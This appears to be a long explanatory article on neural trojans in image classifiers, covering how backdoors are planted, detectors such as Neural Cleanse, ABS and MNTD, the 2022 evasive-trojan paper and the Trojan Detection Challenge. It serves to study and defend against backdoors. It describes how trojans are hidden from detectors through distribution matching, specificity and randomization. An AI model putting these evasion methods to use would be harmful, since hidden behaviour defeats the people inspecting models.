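# Evasive Trojans and the Difficulty of Detecting Hidden Behavior in Neural Networks

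## Neural trojans and the detectors that look for them

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior planted in a neural network that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The network performs about as well as any other until it sees the trigger, when it gives an answer the attacker picked in advance. Both names come from older kinds of malicious software, and *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses them for the same attack. A detector examines a whole network and scores how likely it is to contain a trojan, without having seen the trigger. Researchers began to debate how well detectors can work in 2022, when contestants in a public competition found trojans that had been built to evade detection. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), a report on that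 competition, still calls the question unsettled.

### A digit classifier with a second behavior

An attacker could hide a trojan in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The usual data for this task is MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images. For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, and the digit with the largest becomes the label. The attacker trains the network to label any digit as an 8 when a small patch of bright pixels appears in the corner, and to label digits correctly when the patch is absent. The patch is the trigger, 8 is the target label, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that get the target label. Because the target label is the same for every digit, this is an "all-to-one" attack, the kind that most of the detectors below assume.

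Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted trojans of this sort by poisoning the training data. They added the bright pixels to copies of some training images, changed the labels on those copies, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. The architecture didn't change, so the same weights had to produce both behaviors. Their main digit experiment was slightly narrower than the example above, since each trojan made the network misread one chosen digit as one other. They tried all 90 pairings, and the error on triggered images never exceeded 0.09%. On clean images the trojaned networks did at most 0.17 percentage points worse than an ordinary one, and sometimes a little better, so a test on clean images could not have exposed them. They also planted a trojan in a street-sign classifier and stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign. The network labeled it a speed-limit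 sign with 95% confidence.

A patch trigger replaces a few pixels, while the other standard type, the blended trigger, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a Hello Kitty picture and an image of random noise as triggers, blending them into photographs of faces so faintly that a person would hardly notice. Adding 115 such images to a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 80%. They also measured how often a wrong trigger worked, and held that this rate should be zero for a good attack. This property is called specificity, the degree to which a trojan responds only to its own trigger.

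One formula covers both types. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, write the triggered image x′ as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

where x is the original image, t the trigger pattern, m a mask that is 1 where the trigger applies and 0 elsewhere, and α the transparency. For a patch, m is 1 on a small square and α is 0, so the pattern simply overwrites the pixels. For a blended trigger, m is 1 everywhere and α is high. Xu and colleagues drew α between 0.8 and 0.95, which means that the trigger supplied only 5 to 20% of each pixel. On MNIST the attack still succeeded 99.68% of the time.

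How visible a trojan's trigger is and how easily the trojaned network can be detected are separate matters, as the website of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) points out. A nearly invisible trigger helps the attacker against a person who looks through the training images, but a purpose-built detector may still pick out the finished network easily. At least in principle, an attacker could also use a brightly colored sticker as the trigger and produce a network that resembles a clean one in every way a detector can measure. The term "evasive trojan" refers to hiding the trojan from detectors that examine the network, not to hiding the trigger in the image.

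### What the user of a finished network can check

Gu and colleagues considered a user who either pays an outside party to train a network or downloads a trained network and adapts it. In both cases the user can measure the network's accuracy on held-out images and will reject it if it does badly, so a competent attacker makes sure that it does well.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people got their networks. The most popular source at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of 39 pretrained networks. Twenty-two of its entries gave no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file is the one its author posted. One popular entry had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. The competition's website names Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, two model-sharing libraries, as places where an attacker might now release a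 trojaned network.

Even a careful buyer has difficulty detecting a trojan. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) observed in *Neural Trojans* that the buyer can test a network only with ordinary inputs and has no clean copy for comparison. An occasional error isn't proof of a trojan, because all networks make some errors.

The defender has the network, some computing power and usually a few correctly labeled images, but neither the trigger nor the original training data. Some defenses screen inputs while the network is running or inspect the training set for poisoned examples. The detectors discussed here must determine whether the network itself contains a trojan before any triggered image appears.

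### Searching for a small trigger

Making a clean network classify every digit as an 8 requires changing much of each image. In a trojaned network, the attacker's patch already does this, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this difference to build a detector in *Neural Cleanse*. Searching for an input pattern that would work as a trigger is called trigger inversion.

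The search treats each label in turn as a possible target. For the label 8, it starts with some mask and pattern, applies them to a set of clean images, and adjusts both by gradient descent, that is, in small steps that each lower a total cost. The cost is

(error in getting the label 8) + λ · (size of the mask)

The first part falls as the network classifies more of the images as 8, and the second part penalizes a large trigger. The procedure adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the network classifies more than 99% of the images with the trigger as 8. Repeating this for every digit gives ten candidate triggers and their sizes.

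Neural Cleanse then checks whether one of the triggers is suspiciously small. It takes the median trigger size, then the median distance of the sizes from that median, and multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its trigger size from the median size, divided by the result. For example, suppose five labels have trigger sizes of 12, 55, 60, 62 and 70. The median is 60, the distances are 48, 5, 0, 2 and 10, and their median is 5. The smallest trigger then has an index of 48 / (5 × 1.4826), or about 6.5. A trigger counts as a trojan if it is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, and its label is the presumed target.

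Wang and colleagues tested this on six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned network had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. On MNIST, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search recovered a pattern of size 12 in the same place. In a face-recognition network from another research group, the pattern it found was less than a tenth the size of the real trigger and sat elsewhere in the image, but it still activated the trojan. Trigger inversion therefore benefits when trojans have poor specificity, meaning that they respond to rough approximations of their trigger. The method also raised false alarms about individual labels, flagging 23 besides the real target in a network with 1,283 faces.

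Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that are not small. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object. With one common architecture, it detected every trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. They also found that its search can settle on a natural feature instead of the trigger. When the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target was "airplane," about 40% of the runs produced something more like a wing, which also pushes images toward "airplane" but is not unusually small.

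### Stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a detector by Liu and colleagues, starts by looking inside the network for a neuron that can make the network output one particular label whatever the image shows. The name refers to the old practice of applying a current to part of a brain and watching what happens.

ABS runs a clean image through the network and records the activation of every neuron, the number that each passes on to the next layer. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed, and tracks the score of each label. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image. As the activation rises toward 70, one label's score increases sharply and overtakes the rest. ABS repeats this with images of other classes and keeps the neurons that raise the same label's score every time. It also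 gives priority to neurons that raise one label's score much more than the runner-up's, because a neuron that responds to a common visual feature tends to raise the scores of several labels.

Ordinary neurons can pass this test, so ABS checks the ten best candidates further. For each one, it tries to construct an input pattern that drives the neuron to the suspicious value while changing neighboring neurons as little as possible. This is usually hard in a clean network, because any change to the image affects many neurons at once. If ABS can build the pattern, and the pattern makes the network classify images as the target label, the network is probably trojaned.

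ABS needs only one clean image per label. Liu and colleagues ran it on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, a far larger trial than the six pairs used to test Neural Cleanse. In the trojaned networks, the rebuilt triggers switched between 77% and 100% of the test images to the target label. Most clean networks scored much lower, but a few trained on CIFAR-10 reached 80%. Some of the patterns responsible looked like antlers and made the network classify other images as "deer". The network had learned this feature without anyone planting it, and the feature was so strong that it behaved much like a trigger. This suggests that the distinction between a trojan and a naturally learned shortcut is not perfectly sharp. ABS also assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to produce the target label, and Liu and colleagues concede that it may fail against attacks where this is untrue.

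### Learning from example networks

Neural Cleanse and ABS each rely on a theory of what a trojan does to a network, while Xu and colleagues' detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), learns from examples. MNTD is a meta-network, a classifier whose input is another network or that network's outputs for chosen queries.

The defender first trains a few thousand small networks on the same task as the suspect network, forming a reference set with which the detector can compare it. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones, with triggers that varied randomly in shape, position, transparency and target label. The reference networks don't need to be very accurate. The defender had only 2% as many images as the full training set, and the clean MNIST networks in the reference set reached 95.14% accuracy, compared with 98.47% for the networks under examination.

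MNTD then feeds ten images to each example network and records the outputs. A digit classifier gives ten outputs per image, or 100 numbers in total. A small classifier takes these numbers and outputs a score for whether the network is trojaned. The ten images start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the small classifier to better separate trojaned networks from clean ones. After training, MNTD can check a suspect network with ten queries and no access to its weights.

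MNTD looks for a statistical difference in the networks' answers, which no one has to describe beforehand, so it needs no assumptions about small triggers or single neurons. But it depends on the reference set, and a defender who has only clean examples does much worse (see the scores below).

### Scoring a detector

Researchers commonly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned networks scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean networks scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean network, only the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector 100%. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off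 between "clean" and "trojaned", which is convenient for comparing methods, but anyone who uses a detector must still choose one.

Xu and colleagues compared their detector with Neural Cleanse, which they ran themselves, and with a version of MNTD that had only clean examples to learn from:

| AUROC | MNIST, patch | MNIST, blended | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 92.43% | 89.94% | 53.71% | 57.23% |
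| MNTD | 99.77% | 99.99% | 91.95% | 95.45% |
| MNTD, clean examples only | 61.63% | 50% or less | 63.99% | 73.77% |

A defender who knows that a network is trojaned will also want to know the trigger and the label it produces. Target label prediction is the task of identifying the label. It is scored by accuracy, so guessing among ten digits earns about 10%. Trigger synthesis is the task of finding the location and shape of a patch trigger. It is scored by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that the guess and the true patch share, divided by the number that either covers. If the true patch is a 4-by-4-pixel square and the guess is the same square moved two columns to the right, they share 8 pixels and together cover 24, for a score of 33%. Neural Cleanse and ABS normally produce both a label and a pattern. MNTD produces only a score for the whole network unless its output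 layer is changed.

By 2022 the common impression was that detection worked rather well. Mazeika and colleagues reported that detectors exceeded 90% AUROC on existing attacks in many cases, and the competition's website, citing ABS, said that standard trojans might be easy to detect. Neural Cleanse scored near chance on CIFAR-10, but MNTD did better on the same networks, so the failure could be attributed to Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues had even tested MNTD against an attacker who knew how it worked, and a version of MNTD with some randomly chosen parts kept an AUROC of around 90%. Such tests were uncommon, however. Most of the good results came from trojans designed to have a high attack success rate and normal accuracy on clean images, but not to make the network itself hard to distinguish from a clean one.

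## The case that trojans can be hidden: the 2022 paper

In 2022 Mantas Mazeika, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and five colleagues set out to measure how far detection scores fall when the attacker tries to hide the trojan. Researchers had worked much more on hiding triggers than on hiding the networks that respond to them, so existing detectors' high scores were little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who tried to evade them. The group submitted its paper, *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (deep neural networks), to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Mazeika and colleagues cite the paper as a companion to their competition report and name no conference or journal for it.

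In April 2022, Qiu, Ma and colleagues also criticized the field for overlooking the robustness of its own defenses, and found cases where Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD were each unreliable. Mazeika, Zou and colleagues went further by adding an attacker who deliberately hides the trojan.

In the competition report, Mazeika and colleagues justified inventing a better attack to study defense. They argued that if serious, undetectable trojans are possible, it is better to know, because defenders can then work out who could plant them and how to limit the damage. They also used only small image classifiers.

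### A test that favors the defender

A reader posted a Chinese summary of the paper and its reviews on CSDN, a site for programmers, under the title *论文阅读笔记* ("Paper Reading Notes"). According to this summary, the attacker trains the network, controls every part of the process and then hands the network over. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

In return, the defender gets clean data and a training set of clean networks and evasive trojans, with the trojans made by the same method as the ones to be found. The defender also knows how the attacker chooses triggers (for example, as random patches in random places), but not which trigger a suspect network contains.

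People who download networks from the internet don't have hundreds of similar trojans to train a detector on. The detector in this test does, so if it fails, the novelty of the attack can't be the reason, which makes the failure more informative. Success is weaker evidence, because a real user may face an attack that nobody has seen.

MNTD and one of the detectors described below learn from the example networks, and another uses the knowledge of how triggers are chosen. However, the extra help is of little use to Neural Cleanse and ABS.

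### Three clues to remove

The method combines distribution matching, specificity and randomization. Distribution matching keeps a trojaned network's weights and outputs within the range that is normal for clean networks. Specificity stops the trojan from reacting to patterns other than its own trigger, which could reveal it. Randomization removes quirks that trojaned networks would otherwise share, which a detector could learn from some of them and recognize in the rest. None of these techniques targets a particular detector, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the buyer will run.

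Specificity is the least obvious of the three clues. According to the reading notes, the paper faults earlier work for treating a trojan as specific enough if the network stayed accurate on clean images. That is a little unfair to Chen and colleagues, who measured the effect of wrong triggers in 2017, though they did so because they wanted a trigger that worked like a private key, which nobody else could use by accident. Mazeika, Zou and colleagues cared about wrong triggers because a defender can try thousands of them with almost no effort. Clean networks also make mistakes when someone pastes a strange pattern onto an image, so a network that ignored every wrong trigger would look odd too. To pass for clean, a trojaned network has to react to wrong triggers roughly as a clean one does.

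### Six detectors and 6,000 networks

Mazeika, Zou and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and three simpler detectors.

The first simple detector uses only a network's accuracy on clean images. Attackers take care to keep this accuracy high, so a buyer who examines a single network would learn little from it. But clean networks trained in the same way differ very little in accuracy. If trojans lower accuracy by even a fraction of a percentage point on average, the less accurate networks will be trojaned somewhat more often than chance, and the AUROC will rise above 50%.

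The second detector tests specificity by inserting random triggers into images. It averages the probabilities that the network then gives to each label and computes the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For example, if a digit classifier is tested on equal numbers of each digit and random triggers have no special effect, the average probability of each digit is about 10%, and the entropy is about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten labels. If the network contains a trojan with the target label 8, and half of the random triggers set it off, the average probability of an 8 rises to 55%, each other digit falls to 5%, and the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits. The detector treats low entropy as a sign of a trojan, so it doesn't have to find the real trigger.

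The third simple detector uses weight analysis, which examines a network's parameters without running the network on any images. A network has too many parameters for a classifier to learn which ones matter from a few hundred examples, so the detector reduces them to a short list of summary statistics and feeds these to a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each statistic by a number learned from the example networks, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It is hard to think of a simpler detector, apart from the accuracy check.

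The experiments used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 kinds of object instead of ten) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). The networks ranged from a five-layer model for the digits in MNIST to a vision transformer, a more recent design, for the traffic signs. For each dataset, Mazeika, Zou and colleagues tested both standard and evasive trojans, with patch and blended triggers. They trained more than 6,000 networks in total.

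### How much harder detection became

According to the reading notes, the evasive trojans had about the same attack success rate as the standard ones, and the networks carrying them were about as accurate on clean images. The detectors generally did worse on the evasive trojans than on the standard ones, across the datasets and both kinds of trigger.

People close to the work have described the size of the drop quite differently. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, covered the paper in its newsletter. That issue, *MLSN 7 an example of an emergent internal optimizer*, called evasive trojans "slightly harder to detect and substantially harder to reverse engineer." But Mazeika and colleagues wrote that the detectors' performance on them was "substantially lower."

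In a small test for the competition, the same team made standard and evasive trojans for MNIST with the paper's methods, leaving out randomization, and tried MNTD and the accuracy and specificity detectors on both. The best of the three detectors scored 94.1% on the standard trojans and 73.9% on the evasive ones, even though MNTD had trained on examples of the trojans it was looking for.

Whether that is slight depends on what the detector is for. Suppose the scores of clean and trojaned networks follow bell curves of equal width, and a buyer will tolerate false alarms on 5% of clean networks. A detector with an AUROC of 94.1% would then catch about 71% of trojans, and one with an AUROC of 73.9% would catch about 23%. The detector would therefore miss more than three quarters of the evasive trojans, though it would still do better than random guessing, which would catch 5%.

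For each group of trojans, Mazeika, Zou and colleagues also reported the six detectors' average and highest scores. The highest score matters more for security, because a defender can run all six. But it somewhat overstates what a defender could achieve, because the defender wouldn't know beforehand which detector to trust.

The reader who wrote the notes was struck by how well Neural Cleanse detected blended triggers. These cover the whole image, and Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, so it should have struggled with them. Xu and colleagues had seen something similar on MNIST, where it scored nearly as high on blended triggers as on patches. A detector's assumptions are evidently a poor guide to which trojans it will miss, so finding out requires testing it.

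### Harder to reverse-engineer

The paper also measured how well the detectors could identify the target label and the trigger of a network known to be trojaned. Performance fell more on this task than on detection when the trojans were evasive. According to the reading notes, Neural Cleanse identified the target label almost perfectly on standard trojans but did little better than guessing on evasive ones.

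Mazeika, Zou and colleagues had not designed the trojans with this in mind, and the result surprised them. In hindsight, specificity probably explains much of it. Neural Cleanse's search depends on rough approximations of the trigger having some effect. If only the exact trigger works, the search may never get close to it. It will then find an ordinary, large pattern for the target label, just as it does for the other labels, and the smallest pattern will belong to the target label only by luck.

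Results for trigger synthesis, the task of locating the patch, were more mixed. MNTD and the weight-statistics detector did worse on evasive trojans than on standard ones, while Neural Cleanse and ABS scored about the same on both. This may only be because their scores on standard trojans were already too low to fall much. On similar trojans in the competition, Neural Cleanse's guesses overlapped the true patch by 6.6%.

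How much this matters depends on the user. Someone choosing among downloaded networks can throw away a suspicious one without knowing what the trojan does, but an organization that has already been using the network needs to find out what the attacker wanted and which past decisions to check.

### What the reviewers objected to

According to the reading notes, the reviewers thought the paper was not novel enough and its evaluation was weak. They pointed out that others had already built evasive trojans for supply-chain attacks, and that the paper did not compare its method with theirs. In the closest earlier work, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022) had trained trojans and a detector against each other in turns. The paper instead compared its method with standard patch and blended trojans, which researchers had repeatedly shown to be easy to detect.

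The reviewers added that this comparison was uneven, because the standard attacks need only poisoned training data, whereas the evasive ones need control of the whole training process. Some of the evasive trojans' advantage may therefore come from the attacker's greater control. This is a fair criticism of the claim to have found a better method, but it weakens the claim that trojans can be made hard to detect less, since that would hold even if an older method had hidden them equally well.

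The complaint that the detectors were not the best available is more serious, because the paper's conclusion is about how hard detection is. Mazeika and colleagues called three of them, Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, some of the strongest detectors of the time. But the versions tested may have been weaker than the originals. On the Trojan Detection Challenge's forum, the organizers said they had rewritten Neural Cleanse in different software and adapted ABS to work with their networks, and had not yet asked the original developers to check either version. If the paper used the same code, a few of the low scores could be due to these changes rather than the trojans.

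Reviewers also wanted a better explanation of how the paper compares trojaned and clean networks. It uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group must move to match those of another. Suppose that two trojaned networks score 1 and 3 on some measure and two clean ones score 2 and 5. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 5 gives an average distance of 1.5, while the other matching gives 2.5, so the distance between the groups is 1.5. Finding the best matching takes a lot of computation for large networks, and the reviewers could not tell how the paper approximated it. One reviewer also asked why it compared the networks' final outputs and not their inner layers. This question is useful to defenders because a detector could look for remaining differences in whatever the attacker did not match.

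The paper did not test whether a user could remove an evasive trojan by training the network a little further on clean data, or by pruning neurons that clean images rarely activate. If either treatment worked reliably, users could apply it to every network they downloaded and would have less need to detect trojans.

The last objection came from a reviewer who noticed that, in some of the paper's results, the weight-statistics detector did better on evasive trojans than on standard ones, and that the paper did not explain why. The paper's argument for randomization suggests a likely reason. Making trojaned networks resemble clean ones tended to change their weights in a coordinated way, which a logistic regression on summary statistics could easily detect. Randomization was supposed to break up this pattern, but the reviewer's observation suggests that it did not always succeed. A defender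 needs only one detector that works, and in these cases trying to hide the trojan made it easier to find with one of the simplest detectors in the study.

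## The case that hidden trojans can still be found: the Trojan Detection Challenge

From July to November 2022, Mazeika, Hendrycks and their colleagues ran the Trojan Detection Challenge for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They used the public competition to look for better detectors and to learn how hard it is to detect hidden behavior when someone has worked to conceal it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, funded the $50,000 prize pool. Mazeika and colleagues reported that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

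Individual tracks were much smaller. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later competition, reports at most 18 teams for the detection task. One team is enough to show that a detector can work, but a handful of attackers may easily miss the best way to hide a trojan. The prize money also favored defenders, with track prizes totaling $37,500 for detecting and analyzing trojans and $8,000 for evading detectors, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page.

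### Five tracks in two rounds

The primary round had four tracks. In the detection track, teams used 1,000 networks labeled as clean or trojaned to build a detector, then scored 1,000 unlabeled test networks. Half of the networks contained trojans, which the organizers made using the 2022 paper's method. The networks covered the same four datasets as the paper, with equal numbers of patch and blended triggers.

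In the target label prediction and trigger synthesis tracks, every network contained a trojan, and teams had to identify its target label or locate its patch. In the evasion track, teams acted as attackers and submitted their own trojaned networks. The final round was another detection contest, using trojans from one of the best evasion entries.

Teams could examine a network's weights and use as many clean images as they liked, but they could not train extra networks, because that would have favored teams with more computing power. Soon after the start, a contestant found a loophole in the practice networks for the detection track. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, Mazeika (2022) banned such shortcuts, for example using a counter left over from training, but allowed anything computed from the trained parameters. Mazeika also replaced the practice networks, and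 MNTD, the detector that learns from example networks, scored nine points lower on the new ones. The organizers suspected that chance variation in the triggers and target labels caused the drop. A detector's score can evidently change that much from one set of networks to another, so small differences between the competition's scores and those in the 2022 paper mean little.

### New detectors against old ones

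The organizers ran Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS as baselines, except that they left ABS out of trigger synthesis. Neural Cleanse was the best of them in all four detection and analysis contests:

| Contest | Measure | Best team | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98% (Exness) | 73.7% |
| Target label prediction | Accuracy | 98.6% (HRI) | 55.7% |
| Trigger synthesis | Intersection over union | 28.4% (HRI) | 6.6% |
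| Final round | AUROC | 100% (Di Tang; IUB) | 60.3% |

The detection test contained 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Exness's detector rated the clean network as more likely to be trojaned in about 50 of those pairs, and Neural Cleanse did so in about 66,000. The next two teams ordered 99.96% and 99.5% of the pairs correctly, so the result did not depend on one lucky entry.

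MNTD reached only 63.4%, but it had little training data. The 1,000 labeled networks came to 250 per dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues had trained MNTD on 4,096 for each task. This makes it a weaker baseline than its reputation suggests. The winners had the same 250 per dataset, though, so the small training set doesn't account for their scores.

The target label results are also encouraging, because newer methods could still recover the label even though evasive trojans had defeated Neural Cleanse. The PurdueRutgers team reached 96.2% by combining K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, which, like Neural Cleanse, search for a working trigger. HRI and Exness also used this approach, called trigger inversion, in part of their work. Mazeika and colleagues note that these methods usually need no example networks, although examples help with tuning. That makes them more practical for someone who has downloaded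 a single network. But the contestants knew that every network in this track contained a trojan, so they only had to pick the most likely label, which is easier than deciding whether any label is suspicious enough to raise an alarm.

Locating the trigger remained difficult. A score of 28.4% means that a guess the same size as the true patch covers about 44% of it. This is far better than Neural Cleanse's result, and the winner's guesses overlapped the patch most of the time, but they would still give an investigator only a rough idea of what the trigger looked like. A perfect score may be impossible in general, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others that work. Mazeika and colleagues thought this was a smaller problem here because they had trained their trojans not to respond to wrong triggers.

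### Reading the weights

Three employees of Exness, a trading company, won the detection track. One of them, Pavel Pleskov, recalled in Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) that they could spend one workday a week on the competition, in addition to their free time. They ran their experiments on a computer that Pleskov had built and kept on a balcony. They went through three different solutions as other teams caught up with them.

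Their detector computed summary statistics of the parameters in each layer, joined these into one list per network, and trained simple regressors on the lists. Suppose a layer has just four weights: −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.05, their standard deviation is about 0.30 and their maximum is 0.5. Computing these three statistics for each of the five layers of a digit classifier would give 15 numbers. A regressor then learns from the labeled networks how to combine them into a score.

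As with the 2022 paper's weight-statistics detector, a short list suits a defender who has few example networks. It also avoids the problem of comparing weights by position. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so a weight in one may have no counterpart at the same position in the other. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the layer's mean or maximum.

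The IUB team, which scored 100% in the final round, trained a deep time-series classifier directly on the networks' parameters. Such a classifier normally learns which patterns in a series of ordered measurements, such as a heartbeat recording, go with which class. A network's parameters also form a long sequence when written out one after another. With this approach, the defender doesn't have to guess which statistics will matter.

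Both detectors are meta-networks in the broad sense, since they take another network as input. Unlike MNTD, they don't use that network's outputs on any image. Mazeika and colleagues found the detectors' success surprising, because a network contains far more numbers than an image, the usual input to a classifier. They inferred that it may be hard to insert a trojan "without leaving a large mark on network parameters", and called this good news for defenders.

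### Scores below chance in the evasion track

Each evasion team had to train 200 MNIST networks with triggers and target labels that the organizers assigned, and the trojans had to work on at least 97% of triggered images on average. The organizers then ran MNTD and the simple accuracy and specificity detectors on these networks and on clean ones the team had not seen. The team's score was the highest of the three detectors' AUROCs, and the team with the lowest score won.

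| Trojans | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% |
| Organizers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| HRI | 54.2% |
| NJUST | 52.6% |
| Di Tang | 49.3% |

Di Tang's score of 49.3% may overstate how well the trojans were hidden, because the scoring rule had a flaw. The accuracy detector treats low accuracy as a sign of a trojan. If a team's trojaned networks were usually a little more accurate than the clean ones, the detector would rank most pairs backwards and might score 20%. The competition's rule counted this as a better result for the team than 50%, even though a defender who noticed the pattern could reverse the ranking and get 80%. A fairer rule would have scored each detector by its AUROC or by 100% minus its AUROC, whichever was larger.

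Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged the problem, which they had not foreseen. They replied that all the winning entries still beat the organizers' evasive trojans once they took it into account, but they did not publish the corrected scores. If they made the correction in the way just described, each winner's corrected score is between 50% and 73.9%, which could mean anything from excellent concealment to a slight improvement over the organizers' trojans.

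The flaw hardly affects MNTD, because it learns from examples which direction to look in. The organizers split each team's networks into five groups, trained MNTD on four at a time, and tested it on the remaining one. It still did no better than chance on the winning entries. Mazeika and colleagues believed nobody had completely fooled MNTD under these conditions before. This result is the best evidence from the competition that attackers can succeed, though MNTD again had few examples, because it trained on only 160 trojaned networks at a time.

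### What the final-round teams had to work with

The organizers had planned to use the winning evasion method for the final round. They instead used NJUST's, which had come second, and did not explain why in their report. Because of the scoring flaw, the ranking does not reliably show which team's trojans were harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS all did significantly worse on NJUST's trojans than on the organizers' own, with MNTD scoring 49.8% and ABS 49.0%.

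The 1,000 networks in this round were all small MNIST classifiers, the simplest of the four kinds in the competition. A score of 100% on them is no evidence about larger networks.

What the 100% means depends heavily on whether the teams could train on NJUST's trojans. The organizers' report describes the final networks but doesn't mention whether there was a training set. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page states that there would be no training data and that teams should use their existing methods "without modification". Mazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, repeated this when the networks were released, explaining that the organizers wanted to evaluate existing detectors and see how they performed on a different kind of trojan. The round lasted three days, from November 2 to 5, and the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page allowed five submissions per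 team.

The winning detectors had therefore learned from labeled examples of the organizers' trojans, then found trojans that another team had made by a different method. This is much more impressive than finding more trojans of the kind they had trained on. It also makes MNTD's score in this round harder to interpret, since MNTD presumably had to learn from the earlier examples too, and the change may have lowered its score.

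Teams had one unusual source of information, the unlabeled networks in the validation and test sets. In August, in a forum thread titled *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (2022), Pleskov asked about learning from networks without labels. Mazeika replied that teams could use statistics of the whole validation or test set, and the organizers changed the rules to say so. In pseudo-labeling, a team runs its detector on the unlabeled networks, then retrains it with those networks added to its examples, using the detector's answers as labels. Teams could also group the networks by similarity, which is called clustering.

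The rules on the Trojan Detection Challenge website made no exception for the final round, although retraining a detector is hard to reconcile with using it unmodified. If teams used the permission in that round, it could have helped them a great deal. Half of the 1,000 networks contained trojans made by a single method, so any quirk those networks shared would have split the set into two groups, and a team would only have had to work out which group had the trojans. Mazeika and colleagues do not report whether Di Tang or IUB did this. Someone checking one downloaded network has no such batch to work with, and although a company that hosts thousands of networks does, half of them are unlikely to carry the same attacker's trojans.

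The organizers' main conclusion holds despite these doubts. They wrote that evading existing detectors is "not a strong assurance of evasiveness against all possible detectors." Once an attacker releases a network, they cannot improve that copy, but defenders can keep testing it with new detectors. In November 2022, three well-known detectors could barely detect NJUST's trojans, but within days two entries could separate them perfectly from clean networks.

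### Whether a trojan has to mark the weights

The organizers also suggest that trojans are hard to insert without leaving traces in the parameters, a stronger claim, which the competition supports less firmly. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, later found such traces in the competition's networks for all four datasets, with AUROCs from 87% to 100%. Exness's simple statistics may not have worked on all four. Mazeika and colleagues credit them with strong results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but leave out the traffic-sign networks, which were vision transformers. Most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network.

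The cause of the marks is less clear. The organizers made their trojaned networks by training clean ones further, and they describe no matching extra training for the clean networks. A detector could therefore have learned to recognize extra training in general. It would still catch trojans made this way, but it would also raise false alarms about harmless networks that someone had adapted to a new purpose. Giving the clean networks the same amount of extra training, without a trojan, would have shown whether the marks came from the trojans or from the extra training.

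The evasion teams also had little reason to hide anything in the weights, because all three detectors that determined their scores used only a network's outputs on images. The final round showed that trojans hidden from those detectors had left traces elsewhere, and it ended before any attacker could respond to Exness or IUB. The organizers' own trojans are a better test, because their method was designed to keep trojaned networks similar to clean ones. But their description of how they made the detection networks doesn't mention randomization, the part of the 2022 paper's method meant to remove quirks that trojaned networks share.

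The 2022 paper, which Pleskov co-wrote, comes closest to showing what happens when the attacker does respond. Its weight-statistics detector was much like Exness's, and randomization apparently did not always defeat it.

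## What decides whether a trojan can be found

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

The 2022 competition left open whether every trojan leaves a trace in a network's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some networks, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient detector will find, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The result covers every such detector, including ones nobody has invented yet.

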